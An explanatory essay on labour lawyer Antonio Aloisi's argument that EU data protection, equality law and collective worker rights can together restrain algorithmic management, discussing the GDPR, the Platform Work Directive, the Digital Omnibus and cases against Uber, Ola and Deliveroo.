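# Antonio Aloisi on data protection, non-discrimination and collective rights against algorithmic management

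## What problem does Aloisi see, and what does he propose?

Antonio Aloisi is a labour lawyer who studies algorithmic management, the use of software to perform or assist with managers' tasks, such as recruiting, assigning work to, monitoring, rating, paying, disciplining and dismissing workers. He has been an associate professor of law at IE University in Madrid since 2024, according to IE University's *Antonio Aloisi*. In 2020 he won an EU research fellowship for "Boss Ex Machina", a project on automated decisions in employment. In 2022 he and Valerio De Stefano, of York University in Canada, published the book *Your Boss Is an Algorithm*.

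Aloisi argues that existing EU law can help restrain employers who manage through software, provided workers use several branches of it together. He makes this argument in *Regulating Algorithmic Management at Work in the European Union* (2024), a peer-reviewed article in the *International Journal of Comparative Labour Law and Industrial Relations*. The accepted manuscript dates from October 2022, so he discusses the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive as drafts. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and the directive regulates algorithmic management on digital labour platforms such as food-delivery apps. The EU adopted both in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

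### What the software does

Aloisi defines algorithmic management broadly, to include both software that replaces a manager's decision and software that only supports one. A supervisor who approves a computer-made rota therefore practises it, as does a platform whose program suspends a driver's account unaided. The software need not be AI. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, use much the same definition and include tools without AI. The distinction between AI and other software has legal consequences because, as the OECD points out, the AI Act covers only some of the tools in use.

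Couriers and drivers on digital platforms were the test case, but Aloisi's examples come from across the economy and every stage of a job. In hiring, software selects who sees a vacancy, sorts applications and scores recorded interviews on features such as facial expression, tone of voice and talking speed. People who aren't shown the vacancy never learn that the job existed, so they have no rejection to challenge. Scheduling programs such as Kronos, Onshift and Dayforce forecast customer numbers from sales and weather data, and employers then move shifts to cut idle time. Other programs monitor workers by logging their keystrokes or watching them through a webcam. In *The laws and flaws of AI management in the workplace*, Aloisi adds maintenance workers whose employers time each client visit, and warehouse managers who get a reminder when too many of their team fall below the average. Ride-hailing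 drivers went to court in Amsterdam alleging that an algorithm had fired them.

How common this is depends on what one counts. On 14 October 2026 the European Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick EU-wide poll, of small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of the firms use AI or algorithmic management and another 21 per cent plan to. The 42 per cent covers more than managing staff by software, since a firm with only a customer-service chatbot also counts. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that, among firms already using the tools, 36 per cent use them for performance monitoring and 30 per cent for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. EUbusiness presents the 36 per cent as a share of all the firms interviewed,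 but the Brussels Times must be right, because the most common use, customer service, stands at 47 per cent, more than the share of firms using any of the tools. On that reading, roughly 15 per cent of the firms in the poll monitor performance this way.

Forty-nine per cent of the firms said they do not trust such systems for decisions about staff. The subtitle of Aloisi and De Stefano's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) contrasts them with the 42 per cent who "already use it", which wrongly implies that all of those firms use AI for staffing decisions. The body of the article reports the 42 per cent figure correctly.

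Milanez and colleagues drew on answers from more than 6,000 firms in six countries, and OECD's *AI and work* reports that 90 per cent of American managers said their firm provides at least one of 15 listed tools, compared with 81 per cent in France and 76 per cent in Italy. Many of the 15 tools are ordinary software, so the list will catch far more firms than a question about AI. Workers report lower rates than managers. The Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed over 70,000 workers in 2024 and 2025, and Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* puts the share under algorithmic management at about a quarter, with 37 per cent saying their employer tracks their working hours.

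Full automation is rare by any of these counts. In the Eurobarometer, 90 per cent of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated. This matters because the best-known rule on automated decisions in EU data protection law covers only those made without a human. The remaining tools can still do harm. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), found that most of them assist managers and often make work more intense.

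### More power, weaker limits

According to Aloisi, labour law has always both legitimised and limited the employer's authority to give orders, check the work and punish failures. An employer who dismisses someone for misconduct has to give reasons and let the worker respond to the evidence. Working-time rules stop the employer from intruding on the rest of the worker's life, privacy rules restrict what the employer may record, and in a number of countries worker representatives must have a say before the employer introduces new monitoring equipment. Many of these limits are procedural, which means they leave the decision with the employer but require steps that someone else can check.

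Software extends managerial authority. A supervisor on a shop floor sees some of the work some of the time, whereas control by software, Aloisi writes, can be "perpetual rather than periodic". It also covers people working from home and self-employed people who are supposed to organise their own work. Orders become less necessary, because workers who know that everything they do feeds a score, and that a low score means fewer shifts, will correct themselves in advance.

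The same features weaken the limits. In a dismissal, a worker can answer an accusation of lateness on 4 March. It is far harder to answer a low rating that a program calculated from dozens of measurements, especially if their weights have since changed, one company wrote the program, another supplied the data and the employer only bought the result. The worker still has a right to reply, but has little to reply to, and it is not clear who should answer. Scheduling raises a similar problem, because a 2019 EU directive is supposed to give workers predictable conditions, but a rota that changes with the weather forecast makes it hard to plan a week. Aloisi thinks workers are also slow to object because the change is gradual and impersonal, and comes with promises to cure favouritism and bottlenecks.

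However, Aloisi holds people responsible rather than the software. In his view, talk of impenetrable "black boxes" obscures the fact that people chose the tool, set its goals and approved its data, often when something less intrusive would have worked.

His own fieldwork only partly supports this diagnosis. For "Boss Ex Machina" he studied the experiences of private-sector employees in Italy and Spain, outside the platform economy. In the slides of his October 2022 talk, *Algorithmic management meets EU law*, he reports "scarce penetration of modern tools" and concludes that a firm's organisational structure explained workers' conditions better than its technology did. Managers did use technology to extend their authority and make it routine. But a traditional hierarchy using only spreadsheets can also produce much of what the employees complained about, such as micromanagement and endless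 self-reporting. The later surveys suggest that the tools have since become common, though they cannot show how much of the pressure on workers comes from the tools and how much from the firms that buy them.

### Human managers are biased too

Defenders of these systems point out that human managers have favourites, hold prejudices and make mistakes, and that a program applying one rule to everybody might be fairer. The managers Milanez and colleagues surveyed thought the tools often improved the quality of their decisions.

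Aloisi concedes that human bosses are "far from perfect" but argues that comparing them with software applies a double standard, because it sets people at their worst against an ideal system that does not yet exist. Legal systems also have long practice in dealing with bad human decisions, a point he takes from the legal scholar Karen Yeung. People tend to take more care over decisions they expect to answer for, and they can bend a rule in a case nobody foresaw. A flawed program can also do harm on a larger scale than a prejudiced manager in one department, since it can process thousands of cases at once. A manager whose company has paid a lot for a supposedly infallible system will hesitate to overrule it.

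This is a good reply to the claim that human bias is a reason to do nothing, which is the claim Aloisi has in mind. It does not show that software is worse than a manager in any given case. That would require comparing a particular tool, as installed, with the particular managers it replaced, and Aloisi offers no such comparison. Scale can also help, since an employer who finds a fault in one program can correct it for everyone at once, but would have to correct forty biased managers one by one. The law's long experience with human decisions is a real advantage today, but Aloisi's proposal would reduce that advantage by putting software under the same kind of scrutiny.

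Aloisi needs only the more modest claim that workers should be able to learn the reasons for a decision and contest them, whether a person or a system made it. The survey evidence supports this claim. The managers who told Milanez and colleagues that their decisions had improved also complained that accountability was unclear and that they could not easily follow the tools' logic. Workers have little chance of understanding that logic if their managers cannot.

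### The proposal

The EU has had no single law on algorithmic management that covers all workers. *Regulatory responses to algorithmic management in the EU* (2024), by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, describes a set of separate instruments on data and on individual and collective rights. Aloisi wants to make these instruments work as one system.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs what organisations, including employers, may do with personal data. The EU equality directives forbid unequal treatment at work because of a protected ground, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age. Information and consultation is the employer's duty to tell worker representatives about a planned change and hear their views before deciding. A 2002 directive sets the general EU framework for this duty. Some national laws go further and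 provide for codetermination, which requires the representatives' agreement to certain changes.

Aloisi argues that these three areas of law build on one another. Data protection lets workers see how decisions are made, equality law lets them contest those decisions, and collective rights make both usable and give workers a part in designing the systems. In a hypothetical case, a warehouse uses software to rank its staff and offers the best shifts to those at the top. A woman who works part-time notices that her shifts keep getting worse.

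Under the GDPR, the employer should have written an impact assessment, which analyses the risks to the people concerned, before switching the system on. She can also use her access right to obtain her data and, where the law treats the ranking as an automated decision, an explanation of its logic. Suppose she learns that the ranking rewards long average hours. The GDPR alone may not help her much more, because a company can explain a harsh ranking and still keep it. But more women than men work part-time, and Aloisi's article mentions average working hours as a possible proxy for sex. She may therefore have a claim of indirect discrimination, which concerns a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. That claim depends on the ranking's effect, so she does not have to prove how the program works.

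A worker who acts alone will still struggle. Her own score shows no pattern until someone compares it with her colleagues' scores, and she may be afraid of losing the shifts she has. A union or works council can collect the data, find an expert and bring the case. It can also negotiate with the employer, before the next system arrives, over whether hours should count at all. Aloisi considers this collective role indispensable. He accepts that data protection is largely defensive and that equality law does not easily cover groups that no protected ground describes, and he writes that legal strategies of this kind are "bound to fail" if workers pursue them only as individuals.

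It is disputed whether the chain is strong enough, and Aloisi himself has become less confident that it is. The University of Oxford's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a policy brief based on work by law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl's team, calls the harms "largely unaddressed" by current workplace rules. In *AI at Work, Algorithmic Bosses, and the Ambivalence of Automation* (2025), Aloisi and De Stefano describe existing safeguards as "ill-equipped", and they now support the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act.

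In the 2024 article, Aloisi describes his approach as "multidimensional, anticipatory and participatory", and each adjective is a criticism of how lawyers have handled the subject so far. By *multidimensional* he means reading the different branches of law together. Lawyers tend to specialise in data protection or in discrimination and to file their cases accordingly, although a single piece of software can raise both issues at once. *Anticipatory* means acting before anyone gets hurt. Most earlier writing on the subject, he says, was retrospective or waited for complaints, and a judgment that comes two years after a dismissal does little for the others whom the same system has rated in the meantime. He favours the impact assessment because it makes the employer think about the risks while the system can still be changed.

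*Participatory* refers to the workers' representatives, whose involvement he calls a "force multiplier". They can negotiate over whether and how the employer adopts a tool, share what they know to help establish the facts and bring lawsuits, and help design the company's practices. They don't need to read code to do any of this. People who do a job know which measurements misrepresent it, and Aloisi expects that letting them help choose the measurements will eliminate the misleading ones and give their colleagues less reason to game the rest.

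## What can data protection law do for a worker managed by software?

Aloisi discusses the GDPR's provisions in the order they would matter to a worker. He starts with the impact assessment, then covers the employer's duties to inform workers and answer their questions, and ends with Article 22, which applies when the system makes a decision.

### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires the assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. An employer always needs one for a "systematic and extensive evaluation" of people by automated means that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The warehouse ranking described earlier would probably qualify. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, also gave the example of a company that systematically monitors its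 employees' workstations and internet use.

In the assessment, the employer has to describe the processing and its purposes, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to workers and say what it will do about them. Aloisi stresses that the employer must update the assessment while the system is in use. He expects the assessment to change what employers do. For example, a firm that has bought its software will first have to find out how it works. If a worker later complains, the assessment is also a written record of what the employer knew and promised.

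That record is useful only to workers who can get hold of it. The GDPR does not oblige employers to publish the assessment or show it to their staff, although Aloisi writes that it is "meant to be accessible by default". Article 35 imposes no duty to disclose it, and the Working Party's guidelines on impact assessments, which Aloisi cites on other points, let the organisation decide whether to publish. A data protection authority can demand the document, but a worker cannot obtain it through her right of access, which covers her own data and the logic of certain decisions.

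The Platform Work Directive does require platforms to give their data protection impact assessments to workers' representatives (Trojsi, 2024, *The confirmed, indeed reinforced, Centrality of the GDPR*). That rule would add little if the GDPR already gave them access. Outside platform work, then, an employer can comply with Article 35 of the GDPR without showing the assessment to any worker.

### Notice and access

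Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require employers to tell workers about automated decisions unprompted. Article 13 covers data that the employer collects from the worker, and Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as customer ratings. The notice must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for the worker. Under Article 15, the right of access, workers can request the same information later, along with their own data.

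All three articles tie this duty to decisions under Article 22, but the words "at least in those cases" leave it unclear whether a worker can also demand the logic behind other decisions.

Under the Working Party's guidelines, the employer must explain in simple terms which factors count and how heavily, but it need not hand over the algorithm. It should add a mathematical explanation if experts need one to check the process. The part-time worker in the warehouse would learn how heavily average hours count in the ranking.

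Aloisi accepts that these rights can disappoint in practice. Employers can give workers large amounts of paperwork that few of them can use, and some scholars believe that the GDPR controls data collection better than the inferences companies draw from the data. For instance, an employer might collect login times properly and then use them to guess who is about to resign.

### Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. A dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract. A worker who loses shifts would have to show that the loss is similarly significant.

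An employer may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the worker, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the worker explicitly consents. Consent is rarely valid at work, because the Working Party considers the relationship too unequal for workers to refuse freely. The contract exception is the bigger problem, since employers can argue that they need automation to run the employment relationship. Aloisi therefore thinks it may be too optimistic to read Article 22 as an outright ban.

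Under paragraph 3, employers who rely on contract or consent must still let the worker obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Aloisi compares this to the long-established principle that people should have a chance to be heard about decisions that affect them, and he notes that the list of safeguards is not exhaustive.

The word "solely" in Article 22 could make these protections irrelevant to most workers, since full automation is so rare. But the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since read the article more broadly, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. The case concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments. The Court held that the agency's score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. A poor score almost always led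 the bank to refuse the loan. According to the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court saw a risk that companies would get round Article 22 if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision.

The ruling should help job applicants whom an outside firm has scored. If the recruiter nearly always follows the score, the score looks much like SCHUFA's, and the recruiter's final approval does not take it outside Article 22. The ruling's effect is less clear when an employer runs the software itself, because the Court was concerned about a gap in protection between two companies, and no such gap exists when one employer both produces the score and acts on it. A worker could argue that a manager who almost always follows a ranking is not really making the decision, but SCHUFA does not settle that case.

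### Is there a right to an explanation?

Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards, but Article 22(3) does not mention this right. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law, although recitals are not binding. Scholars have therefore disagreed about whether the right exists.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR does not give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. In their view, legislators left that right out of the binding article, Article 22, and Articles 13 to 15 require only general information about how a system works. A company has to give the Article 13 notice before it makes any decision, so the notice cannot contain the reasons for one. Because Article 15 uses the same wording, they read it as equally limited.

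Other scholars took the opposite view in two papers from 2017. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued for a right to "legibility", meaning that people must be able to understand the data and the reasoning applied to them. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles relied on the word "meaningful" and wrote that the information must be "useful, intelligible, and actionable" for the person who receives it.

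From general information, the warehouse worker would learn that the ranking takes account of hours, speed and attendance, but she would need an explanation of the decision to learn that she lost the Saturday shifts because of her short hours. Aloisi prefers a purposive reading of the recital, which interprets it in light of what the law is trying to achieve, and does not go through the textual arguments. On this reading, since workers are entitled to contest a decision, they should get the factors and weights they need to do so.

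The CJEU has largely settled the question for decisions under Article 22. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, decided in February 2025, a customer in Austria could not get a mobile phone contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court had already found that the company failed to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the check, and the CJEU had to decide what that information should be. It ruled that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company claiming the information contains a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which will weigh the interests on both sides.

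This is close to the result Aloisi wanted. It also has a stronger legal basis than his argument from the recital, because the Court derived the duty from Article 15, which is binding. Workers still have no clear right to an explanation when a manager uses the software but genuinely makes the decision herself.

### The Uber and Ola cases

Drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, tested most of these rights in Amsterdam. Six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Ola drivers brought a similar case. In a related case, four Uber drivers challenged the company for deactivating their accounts after an automated warning of suspected fraud.

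The first rulings came in spring 2021 and were mixed. The court agreed that drivers had not received meaningful information about their ratings, and rejected Uber's argument that the access requests were an abuse of rights because a union coordinated them. An applicant in the Ola litigation established that an automated system calculated deductions from drivers' earnings, and won the right to know its main criteria and their weight. But the court found that neither an account suspension nor the automated matching of drivers with rides had affected the drivers "significantly" enough for Article 22. Aloisi points out that this is partly at odds with the Working Party's guidelines. It is also discouraging for other workers, because matching determines which jobs drivers get and therefore much of what they earn. A court that finds this insignificant is unlikely to decide differently about a warehouse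 worker who loses a few shifts.

The drivers did better on appeal in 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. In the deactivation case, it found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Uber had not heard their side, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

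Under this reading of "solely", an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process if that person lacks the knowledge or power to disagree with the software. The court also expected Uber to provide the proof, which helps workers because they cannot see what happens inside a review team.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

By 2025 Aloisi had become more critical of the GDPR. In *From 'general' to 'context-specific' data protection for workers* (2025), he, Anne Joppe and Halefom Abraha argue that general data protection law has "structural deficits" at work, where employers have more power and information than workers. They describe the Platform Work Directive as a "targeted refinement" that deals with the GDPR's critical ambiguities and loopholes.

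The directive's rules on algorithmic management protect everyone who works through a digital labour platform, including self-employed people. For an individual worker, the main differences from the GDPR are as follows.

| | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | No duty to show it to workers | Platforms must give it to workers' representatives |
| Explanation | Clear right only for decisions under Article 22 | Right to an explanation of any decision that software takes or supports |
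| Dismissal | Software may decide, within the exceptions and safeguards of Article 22 | A human must decide to restrict, suspend or end an account or contract |
| Consent | Rarely valid at work, according to regulators | Platforms should not rely on it |

Workers probably benefit most from the change from "solely" to "takes or supports", because they no longer have to prove that no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. They can also ask for a human review, and a platform that has infringed their rights must correct the decision or, if it cannot, pay compensation.

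The directive bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, to collect data while workers are not working or offering to work, or to predict whether they will join a union. It also gives workers the right to take their ratings to another platform.

Trojsi, writing before the 2025 article appeared, reads the same directive as evidence that the GDPR remains central. She compares the GDPR with later EU laws that affect work and finds that almost all of them leave it intact and build on it. The directive uses the GDPR's definitions and impact assessment. The authorities that enforce the GDPR also enforce the directive's data protection rules, with the same upper limit on fines. Trojsi expects that reading these laws together could strengthen workers' protection. Aloisi expressed much the same hope in his 2024 article.

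She is right about how the laws fit together, but this does not show that the GDPR protects workers well enough. Legislators had to write new rules for platform workers on the points where the GDPR was weak or unclear, and those rules do not cover other workers. Aloisi, Joppe and Abraha see this limited scope as the directive's main weakness, and they call for a framework designed for employment that combines data protection with labour law.

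Even platform workers mostly do not have the new rights yet. All but four member states missed the 2 December deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) wrote in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws and that about half of the other 24 states were debating bills. The fourth country to meet the deadline appears to be Lithuania, judging by the countries tagged in Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. An EU directive does not normally bind private companies until a state has put it into national law, whereas the GDPR applies directly. A courier in one of the late countries therefore still depends on the GDPR and existing national law.

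### The Digital Omnibus

The GDPR may soon protect workers less. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission aims to simplify the rules and make European companies more competitive, and estimates that they could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* notes that the Commission also presents the current rules as an obstacle to competing in AI, while insisting that fundamental rights will remain protected. But EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *Beyond Simplification* (2026) that the changes go well beyond simplification and would weaken core safeguards.

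One change would give employers broader grounds to resist access requests. They could argue, for example, that a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute and is not really exercising data protection rights. Uber made a similar argument about abuse in 2021, which failed. *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, published by the German political foundation FES, finds that access is one of the few GDPR rights with a good level of enforcement at work, and that workers use it to obtain evidence for labour disputes. The first platform worker whom an Italian court recognised as an employee had used it this way. Companies may have a fair complaint about requests meant only to burden them, but the proposed ground could also block a request from a driver who wants to know why the app cut her off.

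The other change concerns the contract exception in Article 22. At present, a worker can argue that automation was unnecessary because a human could have made the decision just as well. Under the proposal, that argument would no longer be enough by itself.

Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec studied the amendments' likely effects for the European Trade Union Institute because the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment. They examined how the amendments would have affected four past cases in which workers had won or regulators had acted, including those against Uber and Ola. Turki reports their conclusion that workers might have to write more specific requests, challenge refusals or pay for legal help to get information their employer already holds. In the deactivation case, Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contract with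 the drivers, even though a person could have checked for fraud instead.

A study of this kind can show which arguments companies would gain, but not whether courts would accept them. Because it covers only cases that succeeded, it was more likely to find losses for workers than gains. The point about Uber also needs qualifying, because the safeguards in paragraph 3 apply even when automation is necessary for a contract. Uber would still have had to explain why it did not hear the drivers. The restriction on access seems more serious, because workers who cannot get their data may never discover that they have a case.

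The member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The European Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November and must agree a final text with the Council before any changes can become law.

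## How can a worker prove that an algorithm discriminates?

A worker who wants a ranking changed, and not just explained, needs a rule that the ranking breaks, and Aloisi looks for one in equality law. He likes equality law because it works "at the level of effects", so nobody has to examine the program. This matters because companies often change their code after a decision, and even an expert with full access may be unable to reconstruct the version that made it. The worker also doesn't have to prove intent, so an employer can lose even if it had no idea that its software favoured men.

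This account fits indirect discrimination better than direct discrimination, which also requires a court to ask why the worker was treated as she was.

### Direct or indirect?

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected ground. If the warehouse program took points off every woman, the employer could not defend it by showing that the ranking was useful, because the law allows only narrow exceptions, such as a genuine requirement of the job. But few programmers would write such a rule. The worker would have to link her low score to her sex, or to something that stands in for it, and show that the program treats, or would treat, a comparable man better.

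Indirect discrimination is easier to apply to software because the worker only has to show the ranking's effect on women. But the employer has a defence to such a claim if its rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

That defence can decide a case. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups of people. The company can argue that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe if this is indirect discrimination, but generally not if it is direct discrimination.

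In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers have relied too heavily on indirect discrimination, and that some forms of bias in widely used algorithms may be direct discrimination. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, describes two ways this can happen. The first is the use of a criterion so closely tied to a protected ground that using it amounts to using the ground itself. The CJEU held in *Dekker* (1990) that treating a woman worse because she is pregnant is sex discrimination, and Kelly-Lyth would say the same of a program that gives applicants from girls' schools a lower score. The second is conscious or unconscious bias in the person deciding. She and her co-authors argue that if managers have favoured men for years and a program learns from their decisions to prefer men's traits,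 the law should treat the program like a biased manager.

The second argument would cover far more software but has less support in the case law. Weerts and colleagues, who include all three of its original proponents, accept that judges have handled unconscious bias intuitively and have left no clear test for machines. They therefore limit their framework to the first kind of case and set two conditions. The model must contain a criterion inextricably linked to a protected ground ("proxy capacity"), and it must apply that criterion so that someone is treated worse ("proxy use"). For instance, a photograph may reveal a person's skin colour, but a program that analyses it does not necessarily use that information against them.

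According to Kelly-Lyth, the CJEU has also not decided whether a criterion must overlap almost completely with a protected ground or whether an overlap of 80 or 90 per cent is enough. A warehouse ranking that marked workers down for taking maternity leave would probably meet both conditions. A ranking based on average hours probably would not, because many men work part-time and many women work full-time. The part-time worker's realistic claim is therefore indirect discrimination.

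### The Deliveroo case in Bologna

Aloisi's main example is a case that three local unions brought against the food-delivery company Deliveroo. On 31 December 2020 the Tribunale di Bologna held that the company's system for booking work sessions was indirectly discriminatory.

Riders booked the following week's sessions every Monday, and their scores determined when they could start booking. The best 15 per cent could book from 11 a.m., the next 25 per cent from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m. One rider who had been in all three groups testified that he could book as many as 40 hours in the first, 13 to 17 in the second and only one or two in the third.

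The score had two parts. "Reliability" fell if a rider booked a session but did not log in within the first 15 minutes. "Participation" measured how often the rider was available from 8 to 10 p.m. between Friday and Sunday. The system almost never considered why someone was absent. Riders who were on strike, were ill, had a disability or were looking after a sick child lost points in the same way as riders who had overslept.

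Deliveroo answered that a striker could log in and then refuse every order. But the app accepted log-ins only from inside the delivery zone, so the striker would have had to turn up for work. If the striker had cancelled well in advance instead, the company could have found a replacement and the strike would have had no effect.

The judge concluded that Deliveroo could take the reason for an absence into account but had chosen not to for strikes or illness. The company's own witness said that staff corrected a rider's score after an accident on consecutive shifts or a site crash. By treating people in different situations alike, Deliveroo had put the strikers at a particular disadvantage. It then had to justify the rule, but said little more than that tracking absences was legitimate because riders were self-employed. The judge found this too abstract to count as proof.

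By that time, Deliveroo no longer used scores to decide who could book first. It had ended the practice on 2 November 2020 and asked the court to close the case. The judge refused because the unions also wanted a finding of discrimination and damages. The judge ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision on its website and platform, pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and pay the unions €50,000, but awarded nothing to the riders who had lost work.

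The case supports Aloisi's view that claimants can win without seeing the code. The unions relied on Deliveroo's standard contract, its help pages and witnesses, and the order cites no statistics comparing strikers with other riders. But this system was unusually easy to challenge, because Deliveroo had told riders about both measures and anyone could see that a striker would lose points. A program that works out its own weights for hundreds of variables would be much harder to challenge with evidence such as a help page.

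Workers in other countries may also find it difficult to use this protected ground, because their courts might interpret belief more narrowly. EU law lists belief as a protected ground, but not striking. The judge followed a 2020 ruling by Italy's Supreme Court that discrimination based on "personal beliefs" includes discrimination for union activity.

### Who has to prove what

The equality directives divide the burden of proof. The worker first has to establish a prima facie case, meaning facts from which a court may presume discrimination. These facts must make discrimination plausible but do not have to be conclusive.

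The burden then moves to the employer, which must prove that there was no discrimination. It can try to show that the protected ground had nothing to do with the outcome or, if the claim is of indirect discrimination, justify the rule. Kelly-Lyth argues that a court could reject the justification if the employer cannot explain how its software works. She also thinks the employer should be liable whether it wrote the program or bought it, which would spare the worker from working out which company in the supply chain caused the bias.

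The first step is therefore the hardest, and Aloisi turns to the GDPR for help with it. Through an access request, the warehouse worker may learn her score and how heavily average hours count. The impact assessment, if she can get hold of it, may show that the employer knew the ranking could harm part-time staff. Regulators' guidelines also advise companies to check their data for bias and review their systems regularly, so she can point out any check the employer skipped.

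Kelly-Lyth objects that these rights are too individual to provide the comparison between groups that a claim of indirect discrimination requires. A worker can still use the data she gets through an access request to identify which factor to investigate, but she will need figures from her colleagues or her employer to show its effect. The Digital Omnibus could make it harder for her to get even her own data for a lawsuit.

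### When the employer refuses to answer

EU equality law gives workers no general right to the employer's information, but two CJEU rulings make it risky for employers to withhold it. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency", the employer must prove that it does not discriminate once a woman shows, for a relatively large number of employees, that women's average pay is lower than men's. A worker could rely on *Danfoss* by analogy to challenge a secret ranking, but she would first have to find the averages for women and men.

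In *Meister* (2012), a company rejected a job applicant who said she met the advertised requirements. She wanted to know whether it had hired someone else. The Court held that EU law gave her no right to that information. But it added that a refusal to give any access to information "may be one of the factors to take into account" when a court decides whether there are grounds to presume discrimination.

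*Meister* therefore does not entitle a worker to see the ranking, and a refusal does not automatically shift the burden of proof. The national court has to weigh the refusal with the other facts. The wording also concerns an employer who refuses *any* access, so a company that provides a vague description of its software could argue that the ruling does not apply.

Aloisi would extend *Meister* to employers who resist an access request under the GDPR. This seems reasonable. Meister's prospective employer had no duty to disclose what it withheld, but an employer who ignores a valid access request is breaking the law, which gives a court more reason to suspect that it is hiding something. The Tribunale di Bologna also held a lack of explanation against the employer. When the parties disagreed about whether late cancellations affected riders' scores, the court noted that Deliveroo had never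 explained its calculations and said the burden of proving them fell on the company, which had the information.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. The warehouse has 200 workers, 40 of whom have caring duties. The ranking gives first choice of shifts to 10 of the 40 carers and to 96 of the other 160 workers. Women make up 32 of the carers and 80 of the others, and men and women within each group get first choice at the same rate.

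| Group | Workers | First choice of shifts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Others | 160 | 96 | 60% |
| Women | 112 | 56 | 50% |
| Men | 88 | 50 | 57% |

If carers had done as well as their colleagues, 24 of them would have had first choice. A gap this large would arise less than once in a thousand times if caring made no difference to the ranking. The figures are good evidence that carers are at a disadvantage, but they do not show which part of the ranking is responsible.

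Caring is not itself a protected ground under the equality directives, so a worker has to connect it to one that is. If she cares for a disabled child, she can rely on disability. In *Coleman* (2008), the CJEU held that an employer discriminates directly if it treats a mother worse because her child is disabled. *Bervidi* (2025) extended this protection to indirect discrimination. The Court's press release, *Discrimination at work* (2025), describes a station operator who repeatedly asked for fixed working hours so that she could care for her disabled son.

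*Bervidi* matters for shift rankings, although the case did not involve software. Mondaq's *The European Court of Justice extends protection against discrimination by association* warns employers to be careful with criteria such as flexibility, availability and number of working hours, which a shift-ranking program is likely to measure. The Court also held that employers must make reasonable accommodation for parents of disabled children, unless the burden would be disproportionate. A mother who needs a fixed shift to care for her disabled child can ask for one on that basis without statistics about her colleagues.

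If the carers are looking after healthy children, the worker will probably have to claim sex discrimination. The gap between carers and others is 35 percentage points, but the gap between men and women is only about 7, which could easily be chance in a workforce of this size. She would do better to argue that the ranking harms carers and that four out of five carers are women. The CJEU accepted similar reasoning about part-time workers in *Bilka* (1986), and Aloisi gives the example of parental leave, which more women than men take.

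The directives require a "particular disadvantage" but set no single numerical threshold for it, so the national court has to decide whether the difference is large and reliable enough.

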